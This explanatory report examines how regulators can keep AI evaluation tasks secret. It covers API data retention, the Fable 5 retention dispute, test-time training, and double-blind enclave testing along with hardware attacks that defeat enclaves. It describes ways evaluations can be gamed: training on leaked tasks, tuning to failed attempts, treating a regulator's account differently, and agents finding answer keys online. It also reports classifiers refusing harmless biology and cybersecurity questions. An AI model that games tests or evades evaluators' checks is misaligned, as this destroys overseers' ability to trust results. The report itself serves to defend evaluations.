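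The data company Toloka says it helped create 12,000 prompts in English and French for AILuminate. It also advertises its own ranking of models, Toloka Arena.

Scale AI has a clearer conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on a private leaderboard. A firm in this position could gain by choosing tasks that suit its customers. Even if it never does so, the people who write a customer's training examples may later judge that customer's model, and they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

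Bansal and Maini simulated this effect with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the staff of two data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two new models' responses to 805 other questions. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers in 61% of comparisons, while GPT-4o preferred that model in only 49%.

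The choice of judge clearly mattered, but the experiment doesn't show which judge was biased. GPT-4o's verdict was close to a tie. Claude may have favoured its own style, or GPT-4o may have undervalued a better model. Human judges could also behave differently. The problem mainly affects answers that somebody has to judge by taste, and matters much less for tasks that a script can grade, like the waterworks one.

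Neither company's record shows that a secret task reached a customer's training data. The risk comes from the overlap in business and staff. Bansal and Maini suggest that firms testing models should publish their financial ties to developers. They also propose internal barriers between staff who sell data and staff who run tests, like those that financial regulations require.

A regulator could also look for signs of the problem in its own results. Suppose three suppliers each write 4,000 prompts for a test. A model gives harmful responses to 2% of the prompts from two of the suppliers (160 out of 8,000), but to only 1% of the third supplier's (40 out of 4,000). Chance would almost never produce a gap this large. The third supplier's prompts might be easier, but then other developers' models should also do better on them. If only one developer's model does, the regulator should ask whether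 that developer is the supplier's customer.

### How a curator can skew a test unseen

The organisation that chooses the tasks, often called the curator, can distort a test without leaking anything. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that a private test gives one organisation control over access, updates and scoring. It describes two equally capable models that each solve half the tasks in some field. If the curator keeps only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A will score 100% and B zero, even though each task may be fair on its own.

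A curator can also do this by accident. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, kept only questions that five models had all failed. Wohnig and colleagues argue that this puts those five models at an unfair disadvantage against any new model, which may answer some of the remaining questions. A regulator would make the same mistake if it kept its test difficult by discarding every task that one company's model could solve.

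As safeguards, Wohnig and colleagues propose that a board with rotating members from several institutions oversee the test. The board would publish statistics on the topics and difficulty of each edition, and release the tasks after retiring them.

The statistics would not reveal the trick with models A and B, because the curator could balance the topics perfectly and the two models' average score would still be 50%, as it was before the selection. Outsiders would learn more from the tasks themselves, but these could be released only after the regulator had acted on the results, and tasks with dangerous contents could not be released at all. Outsiders would also see only the tasks that the curator kept, and part of the evidence of bias is in the ones it discarded.

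A better protection is to set the rule for selecting tasks before any model takes the test, and to keep the rejected tasks so that an independent reviewer can check the selection. Writing the tasks before a model appears also helps, because nobody can then choose them to favor or harm that model. AISI already writes tasks in advance, though mainly to save time.

The objection also applies to public bodies. Outsiders can't inspect CAISI's PortBench either, and a government may want its own country's companies to do well. A regulator that holds its own tasks therefore needs an outside reviewer as much as a private curator does.

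### What Illinois's audits will cover

Starting in 2028, Illinois will create regular work for private auditors of AI companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Similar laws in California and New York don't require these audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

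Each large developer must publish a plan that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside testers. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its plan and met the Act's related requirements. The audit rules do not require the auditor to test a model or hold any secret tasks.

These auditors will have technical experts and regular contact with developers, but the Act's confidentiality rules are meant to protect the developer's secrets, not to keep tests secret from the developer. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid notes or copies. The auditor must also describe its methods in a report, and the developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. An auditor that used secret tasks would therefore have to leave them out of the report.

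It is also hard to keep the auditor independent, because the developer chooses it and may pay it. The Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result. But the audit rules do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. If the secret tasks belonged to the auditor, the developer would in effect be choosing its own test.

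The law may therefore do more to create firms that could run a regulator's tests than firms that should own them. Auditors could also check whether a developer has kept its promise not to store or train on the prompts, which a test holder cannot see from outside. If the developer included that promise in its published plan, the auditor would have grounds to demand the internal records.

### Four possible custodians

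The table compares four arrangements for a regulator's tests.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Security | Cost | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator does everything | Strong on classified subjects, uneven elsewhere | No customers, but possible political pressure | Fewest outside readers | High, and usually public | Courts and elected representatives |
| A private auditor holds the tasks under licence | Can pay for specialists | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Depends on the licence terms and inspections | Fees, possibly shared by several regulators | Can lose its licence |
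| A non-profit or consortium holds them | Broadest range of writers | Mixed if developers fund it or take part | Many contributors to vet | Shared among members and users | Its own board and its reputation |
| The developer pays and an outsider holds them | Can be excellent | Weakest, unless the contract denies the developer access and control | Poor if the developer can read the tasks | Lowest for the public | A contract that may itself be secret |

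A regulator has the strongest case for both writing and holding the tasks itself when they are dangerous. It can use people with security clearances, and it has no customers to please. But it is unlikely to employ experts in every subject and language. Even large suppliers lack some expertise. MLCommons' main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture for their Hindi prompts, so MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write 2,000 prompts on hate and sex-related crimes with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists.

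The best argument for a licensed auditor is that it can pay specialists well, serve several regulators from one secure facility, and lose its business if it is careless. For this to work, the regulator should choose the auditor and control the payment. Illinois will charge large developers a fee. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Act, sets the fee at each developer's share of the cost of administering the law. A regulator could fund its tests the same way, so that developers pay without choosing who tests them.

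A consortium can recruit writers from many fields and spread the cost among many users. Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST or MLCommons as a neutral host for secret exams, funded by modest submission fees and public money. This would suit subjects where a leak would spoil the scores but not endanger anyone. But MLCommons has the US tax status of a business association, and developers take part in its work, so it is better placed to be fair between companies than to represent the public against them.

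Letting the developer pay can produce a test that nobody else would fund. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. A regulator could use such a test as extra evidence, but it should not base a decision about a company's model on tasks that the company owns.

For a test that could block a model's release, the best arrangement is probably for several outside suppliers to write more tasks than the regulator needs, and for the regulator to own them all, pick the final set at random and hold it. Developers would share the cost through a fee. Suppose three suppliers each write 400 tasks, and the regulator picks 400 of the 1,200. Each supplier will have written about 133 of the tasks in the test, without knowing which ones. If one supplier leaked everything it wrote, about two-thirds of the test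 would still be secret.

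## How does running a test through a developer's API give it away?

A regulator that owns its tasks and stores them securely still has to show them to the model, usually through the developer's API. It then depends on the developer not to keep or misuse them.

### The path of a prompt

In the waterworks task, an agent looks for a flaw in the control software. The regulator keeps that software and the test script on its own computer. Its testing program sends the model the written assignment, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the files. The program runs the command and returns the output, and the two repeat this until the model finishes. The test script then checks the result on the regulator's computer, so the developer never receives the script.

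The developer receives almost everything else. Many APIs keep no memory of earlier messages, so the testing program resends the whole conversation at every step. If the agent takes 50 steps, the developer receives the assignment 50 times, each time with every file the agent has opened so far. If the model finds the flaw, its reply also contains the answer.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading each message in transit, but the computers that run the model must decrypt it because the model needs readable text. The operator of those computers can then copy the message, unless the decryption happens inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the operator should be unable to read.

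Several systems handle the text after it arrives. A gateway checks the customer's account, counts usage for billing and may write a log. A misuse classifier, a program that looks for dangerous requests, reads the prompt and often the reply. A prompt cache stores text the model has already processed, which saves money when an agent sends the same opening repeatedly.

| Who or what handles the task | What it can read | Why a copy may remain |
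|---|---|---|
| The regulator's testing software | The whole task, including the grading rule | The regulator needs records to check the result |
| The gateway | Prompts, replies, account name and times | Billing and fault-finding |
| The misuse classifier | Prompts and replies | Investigation of suspicious requests |
| The prompt cache | Text that later requests repeat | Speed and cost |
| Human reviewers | Conversations they have permission to open | Notes and case files |
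| The cloud host, if there is one | Whatever passes through or stays on its machines | Its own logs, or storage for the developer |
| A web search service | The agent's search queries | The search company's own logs |

Using a cloud host can make it harder to tell who has the data. In June 2026 Amazon warned customers who turned on retention for one of Anthropic's models that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary, according to an announcement quoted on Hacker News. But Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that retained data stays within Amazon's cloud when customers use its Bedrock service. The arrangement may have changed between the two statements. A regulator should check the terms for its own account on the day it runs the test.

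### What a developer could do with the tasks

The most innocent way for a test to leak is through accidental training. A developer might use customer conversations to improve its next model without noticing that some of them are test tasks. Excluding business customers' traffic from training prevents this, if the exclusion works. Anthropic promises such an exclusion in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

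To train on the test deliberately, someone would have to find the stored tasks and use them despite a promise not to. The company would risk its contracts and reputation, but it could gain a lot if a regulator's approval depended on the score.

Staff can also tune a model to the test without putting any of the regulator's text into the training data. Suppose an engineer reads the failed waterworks attempts, notices that the model misunderstands valve controllers, and orders 500 new exercises on them. The model's score would rise, but a search of the training data for the original task would find nothing. A promise not to train on customers' prompts may not forbid this, so the regulator's contract should also restrict who may read the prompts and what they may do afterwards.

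Finally, a developer could recognise the regulator's account and treat it differently, for example by sending its requests to a more cautious version of the model or giving them more computing time. It could do this without storing or reading any of the tasks. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this to a regulator, but switching models behind an API is easy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its apps automatically passed some prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, based on their topic. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search separate log entries to see which model had answered.

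A regulator could hide its identity by buying access through an ordinary-looking account. But the strongest privacy terms, such as a promise not to store the regulator's test tasks, usually require the developer's approval, and the regulator has to say who it is to get that approval.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs. Anthropic promises in *Zero data retention*, which covers its coding tool, to process the text in real time and not to store it after returning the response, except when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Customers must qualify, and Anthropic must turn it on for them.

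Anthropic lists several ordinary features that can override the promise: certain batch requests (many prompts submitted together), uploaded files, prompt caching and structured outputs, which force the model to answer in a fixed format. If the regulator uploads the waterworks software through the file service, Anthropic keeps it until the regulator deletes it. Structured outputs leave cached data for up to 24 hours. The agreement also excludes test versions of products unless the customer has negotiated otherwise. A member of the regulator's staff could therefore cause a leak by choosing a convenient setting.

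The exception for legal duties became important in May 2025, when a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in the New York Times' copyright case against the company. According to OpenAI, it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers, except those with a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

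OpenAI normally deleted API logs after 30 days, but the court order overrode that schedule for ordinary API customers. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The order did not allow OpenAI to train on the logs. Still, it showed that a promise not to store a task is safer than a promise to delete it later, because a court can stop a company from deleting data it has already stored.

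A regulator cannot verify zero retention from outside, because the model's reply looks the same whether or not the server keeps the prompt. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that customers deserve to know where a provider stores their data, for how long, and what it does with it. An auditor could inspect storage settings, access records and training data, but this would not prove that nobody had copied a prompt before the inspection.

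### Dangerous prompts attract the most attention

Misuse classifiers may also flag the prompts in a test on weapons or hacking, because those prompts resemble the requests the classifiers are meant to catch. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. API customers received a refusal but could choose to have the older model answer.

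Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the classifiers cautious and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

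A regulator that sent its nerve agent questions to this public version could therefore have exposed them without learning what the model knew. The refusals would still have been useful evidence about the filter, but to measure the model's own abilities, the regulator would have needed a version with fewer safeguards, like those that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give CAISI.

For models under its 30-day rule, Anthropic normally deletes prompts and outputs automatically after 30 days, but it can keep them longer if they are flagged or if the law requires it. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

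Anthropic promised in June not to use the retained data "to train new Claude models" or for any purpose unrelated to safety, according to its announcement as quoted on Hacker News. The promise does not rule out using the data to improve misuse classifiers. PureSource News reported that Anthropic would use the data to identify attacks and to reduce the number of harmless requests that the classifiers flag by mistake. Anthropic could do either by adjusting the classifiers based on past traffic, but neither account shows that it trained them on an evaluator's prompts.

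A filter trained on the regulator's questions could block those but miss similar ones, as could a model trained on them. A promise that covers only new Claude models would not prevent the developer from training such a filter, so the regulator should ask for a written ban on using its tasks to train anything, including safety filters.

### Why ARC Prize would not test Fable 5

The ARC Prize Foundation had a policy on API leaks well before Fable 5. Its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests are visual puzzles in which a model works out a rule from a few examples and produces a grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation publishes some tasks and shares a fully private set with only a few trusted parties. It calls the set it uses to test commercial models "semi-private" because those tasks go to outside companies' APIs.

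ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk that they have leaked, because they have been sent to commercial APIs. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. The sets are small, so a single complete test run could expose every semi-private task in an edition.

The ARC Prize Foundation requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention. It signs confidentiality agreements where they apply, keeps web search off, and releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Models may score higher on the public tasks because developers can train on them. If that gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

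This check works less well when scores are very high. A model that scores 99% on the public tasks and 98% on the semi-private ones may have such a small gap only because it can solve nearly everything. The gap can also narrow because a new model is better at unfamiliar puzzles. The comparison can give the foundation a reason to investigate, but it can't prove a leak by itself.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was available to the public. Anthropic required all users of either version to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform and removed the zero-retention option that some business customers had with older models.

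Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look unremarkable alone. Spying and extortion campaigns can also span many sessions and accounts. Anthropic later added that attackers sometimes steal business customers' login details, so an exemption for trusted customers could have helped whoever stole their accounts.

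The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests under these terms because the retention rule would have covered its unpublished tasks. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts, while Artificial Analysis and Vals AI went ahead and published scores.

The foundation's decision was sensible even if Anthropic was honest. A coloured puzzle doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so keeping it for 30 days would have done little for safety. But Anthropic could not tell that a request was harmless without examining it, and it had good reason to look for patterns across requests. A narrow exemption for a known evaluator with harmless tasks might have satisfied both sides, although the account would still have needed protection against theft.

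Anthropic soon had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a government order, according to a statement quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. This made testing impossible, so any delay in ARC's results that summer may have had two causes.

### What changed in September

Business customers also objected to the retention rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicting that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It probably did so more because of commercial pressure than because one puzzle score was missing.

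Under EFS, a customer can keep the monitoring records in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse recent traffic for serious misuse and alert the customer when they find it, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then needs to provide staff to handle the alerts.

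In August, OpenAI was testing something similar, called Private Safety Processing, with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers would either keep their data themselves or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customers controlled. OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or responses behind it.

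These systems would help a regulator because the developer would store fewer copies of the tasks and fewer of its employees could read them. But the model and the monitoring software must still process the text, so the regulator has to trust the developer's description of what happens during the test. EFS makes customer-owned storage, customer-controlled keys and fully automated review separate options, so the regulator would have to turn on each one it needs.

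Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases from autumn 2026. Until then it offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes Fable 5.2 from November, limits that offer to customers' "own internal business applications" and reserves the right to change or withdraw it. A regulator's test of Anthropic's model may not count as one, so the regulator would need explicit written permission.

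ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, it lists Fable 5 at 89.2%, Fable 5.1 at 90.0% and Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) identifies that model's matching ARC-AGI-2 figure as a semi-private score, so the Fable figures are almost certainly semi-private too.

The date of the first Fable test is less clear. The results page lists Fable 5 under 9 June, but that is the model's release date, and ARC was then refusing to test it. The page's ARC-AGI-3 column is blank for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, a Decoder article about a model released on 24 July, cites ARC for a score of around 20% by "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3. Some testing may therefore have happened before September, perhaps on public games only. ARC's policy requires zero retention, but its results page doesn't give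 the terms of the Fable tests.

### Why a question without its answer can be enough

A regulator cannot protect a refusal test by keeping the answer key secret, because the developer already knows that the model should refuse.

A developer can also train on mathematics questions without having the answers, though such questions look safer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues showed how in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. Their method gives the model the same question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. It then adjusts the model to make attempts that reach that answer more likely, and repeats the process.

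Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. In 64 attempts, the right answer should appear about 26 times and each wrong answer at most about six times, so the most common answer will almost certainly be the right one. Training the model to give that answer can make it correct nearly every time, even though nobody has supplied the solution.

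The method works only if the model's most common answer is usually right. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 50% of its attempts, training will reinforce the mistake. But a developer can also ask a stronger model or pay an expert to answer the question. For the waterworks task, the developer could write its own test script based on the software the agent had opened.

Zuo and colleagues tried this on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Training a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the questions, without the answers, more than doubled its score. The model also improved on other mathematics tests, so it had learned more than the answers to those questions.

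Later work raises doubts about what it had gained. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same Alibaba family improved substantially at mathematics even when training rewarded their answers at random, while several other families gained little. The training may therefore have brought out skills or knowledge that Alibaba's models already had, and other models may not gain as much.

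A regulator still has to protect unanswered questions, because the score can rise whichever explanation is right.

### What a web search gives away

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), the Scale AI study that NIST cites, measured how often agents find test answers online. The researchers gave agents questions from three public benchmarks (Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA). For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the test set on Hugging Face with the correct answers attached, and they often acknowledged this in their written reasoning.

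The 15% drop after the researchers blocked Hugging Face applied only to the affected questions. Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, the score on the whole test would fall by less than half a point. Han and colleagues note that a difference of one point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. They also found signs that Hugging Face was not the only source of leaked answers, so blocking one website does not solve the problem.

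The answers to a secret test should not be online, so the agent's own search queries are the larger worry. Suppose the waterworks agent searches for an unusual error message along with the name of the valve controller and the words "remote open". The search company may log the query, and the developer receives it too if it runs the search tool. Someone who sees a series of such queries could work out what the task is about, and perhaps where the flaw is.

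Repeating a test makes it easier to recognize. An agent may enter the same rare phrase each time a new model attempts the task, and the pattern may stand out even if each query reveals only a little. The agent could also paste part of the assignment into a public forum or online tool, leaving a copy others could find.

For most tasks, the simplest protection is to switch web access off. A regulator that wants to test web research could instead save web pages on its own computers and let the agent search those. This would make the test less realistic and require the regulator to keep the pages up to date, but the queries would not go to a search company. The model's developer would still see the queries if the model runs behind an API.

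### Has a developer trained on an evaluator's API traffic?

No direct public evidence shows that a model was trained on tasks an evaluator sent through an API. But good evidence shows that researchers have exposed tasks on a large scale, and that developers could use them.

The best-known count of test material exposed to a developer comes from *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), which examined 255 research papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used OpenAI's data policy to work out which material the company could have used to improve its models, and concluded that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in the first year after the models' release, or roughly 18,000 per benchmark.

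The study measured exposure but could not determine what happened to the samples inside OpenAI. Many of the benchmarks were public, so a model could have learned from them elsewhere. The figures are useful as history, but they do not describe the terms a regulator would get from a developer today.

High scores don't settle whether a test has leaked either. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from a previous record of 7.8%. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement there over Anthropic's previous Opus model. Opus 5 did well on a game with familiar mechanics but worse than its predecessor on a more unusual one. Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games.

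Greg Kamradt of ARC replied that one weak result did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Even if Ning was right about the training, Anthropic would not have needed the secret tasks, because ARC had already published the format and 25 example games.

By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Better reasoning, practice on similar games or both could explain these scores without a leak. If API leaks were the main cause, all three companies would have had to misuse the tasks, and nobody has produced evidence that any of them did.

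A regulator could look for more direct evidence by giving each developer a slightly different version of a task. It might invent a different name for the valve controller in each version, then test whether new models can produce those names. If a developer's next model produced the name that only that developer had received, the regulator would have strong grounds to demand the developer's training records. If the model didn't produce the name, the regulator would have learned much less, because an engineer could have written 500 similar exercises and left the name out.

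## Can the test and the model be kept secret from each other?

A regulator could avoid sending its tasks to the developer if the developer sent its model instead, but the developer would then give up its most valuable secret. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is everything the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is everything the evaluator requires from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. P_E is everything the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is everything the owner requires from the evaluator. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual.

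The weights belong in P_M and the tasks in P_E, but it is less clear that either side needs the other's secret. For an ordinary test, the regulator needs the model's answers but not the weights. It needs access to the model's internals only for deeper work, such as studying what happens inside the model as it answers. The developer doesn't directly need to read the tasks either. But Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, and a developer may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to get it is to watch what the evaluator sends, which includes the tasks.

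In most tests, both sides could keep their secrets if the weights and the tasks could be loaded onto a computer that neither side can read.

The regulator also needs to know that it is testing the right model. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

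### How two parties can share an enclave

Chip makers designed secure enclaves for customers who rent a computer and don't want its owner to read their data. *Double Blind Evals* explains how to adapt these enclaves for two parties who also want to hide their data from each other.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a different key, so a cloud employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. It creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

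Encryption does not stop a program inside the enclave from sending the tasks out, so both sides need to know what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report listing the fingerprints, and each side checks the report before sending anything secret. This process is called attestation. Each side also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

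A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. The paper therefore calls for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file with the same fingerprint.

The two sides then exchange programs, one to run the model and one to run the test. OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs a program only after both sides have approved it. Either side can black out parts of its code to protect trade secrets if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

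After both sides approve, they send the weights and the tasks to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to one or both sides as agreed beforehand, and shuts down. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but should have no other special power over it.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI, without putting either side's real secrets at risk. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of AISI's tasks. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip.

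Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took the computers only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. In the pilot, the researcher who ran the test could see the model's architecture, the arrangement of its internal parts. That did not matter for GPT-2, but a developer would usually want to hide the architecture of a new model.

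Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026 and described it in a technical paper. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenMined supplied PySyft. Google's cloud business supplied the enclave, which combined Intel's TDX with a single H100.

MLCommons provided prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark, which contains finished prompts that no model has yet received. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second test with its own prompts.

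The paper reports neither scores nor the number of prompts. It is evidence that several organisations could agree on such a test and complete it, but it doesn't show how safely the model behaved, or whether the model behaved the same way in the enclave as it does through Google's ordinary API. The testers could have checked this second point by randomly splitting some prompts between the two routes and comparing the results, though this would have exposed the half sent through the API.

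### How much the testers still had to trust Google

The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper is more cautious, because the pilot fell short of its design in three places.

The most serious gap was in the code that ran Gemini. The engineers judged it too much work to rebuild the model entirely from open-source parts, so some of Google's private code remained, and nobody could inspect all of it or check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. This private code handled the prompts after decryption. A fingerprint could show whether the code had changed since it was recorded, but not whether the code kept a copy of the prompts.

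The operating system inside the enclave was better documented. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the process that builds it. But each build includes a private signing key, so an outsider who compiles the same code gets a different file. AVERI therefore had to trust that the fingerprints belonged to the published code.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the paper's ideal design, each side checks for itself and doesn't need to trust anyone else's verdict.

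These gaps matter more because Google also owned the cloud. The guarantee in *Double Blind Evals* assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against the user. That is reasonable when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but here Google was the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. It had also written the code that nobody else could fully inspect, so it might not have needed the chip maker's help.

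There is no evidence that Google read the prompts. The pilot did offer some protection, since a correctly configured enclave should prevent the accidental leaks that can happen through an ordinary API. But the published safeguards would not have ruled out deliberate cheating by Google.

In 2024, by contrast, Microsoft hosted the test and owned neither the model nor the tasks, but nothing in the test was secret. A regulator would need a test with real secrets and a neutral host, and neither pilot had both.

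### When the host can open the machine

Whoever runs a data centre can open its computers, and researchers have found that this is enough to defeat current enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which the team placed a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Because the encryption turns repeated data into repeated scrambled text, the team could use the patterns to work out a key that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine.

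With that key, they could produce a valid-looking report for a computer with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier researchers had put the price of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

A second attack became public in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that takes minutes to install and blocks some new data on its way to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The researchers could use it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, which the Gemini pilot used.

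Intel and AMD responded to the first attack by saying that their products are not meant to withstand someone with physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. That limit is defensible for a customer who rents a machine from a reputable cloud company and mainly fears hackers or other tenants, but it is a poor fit for a test that has to keep the cloud company itself out. Nobody has reported such an attack on an AI test, and a large company would risk a scandal if it tried one. But the regulator would be relying on the company's fear of scandal, as it already does when it accepts a promise not to store prompts.

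Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, address a related weakness. An attestation report shows what software is running but not where the machine is, so an operator could secretly move the work to a computer it can tamper with. They add a second signature, from a security chip that the cloud company certifies, to tie the report to a machine in a known data centre. This assumes that whoever runs the data centre is a disinterested third party, so for a Google model on Google's cloud, it would confirm only that Google held the machine.

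Some attacks don't require opening the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers found that an attacker could let a user check a genuine enclave and then divert the user's data to a compromised machine. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The design in *Double Blind Evals* also ties the two together, so a regulator should ask whether it has the same flaw. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a malicious host read and change memory protected by AMD's enclave technology, which the 2024 pilot used.

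If the enclave were moved to the regulator's building, the developer would instead have to trust the regulator not to tamper with the chips and steal the weights. A better choice is a data centre that belongs to neither side. Both could inspect it, list its processors and accept reports only from those processors. Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain services are already introducing lists of approved processors.

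A neutral host may be hard to find, because the large cloud companies are often the developers' business partners. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions joint work on enclaves by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic.

Some demanding customers do accept Google as a host. According to Google Cloud, Apple runs part of its private AI service on Google's machines, using Intel and Nvidia enclaves. But the two companies developed the software beneath the enclaves together and made it open source, so Apple can see much more of the system than AVERI could see of the code that ran Gemini.

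### Larger models, agents and the cost of agreement

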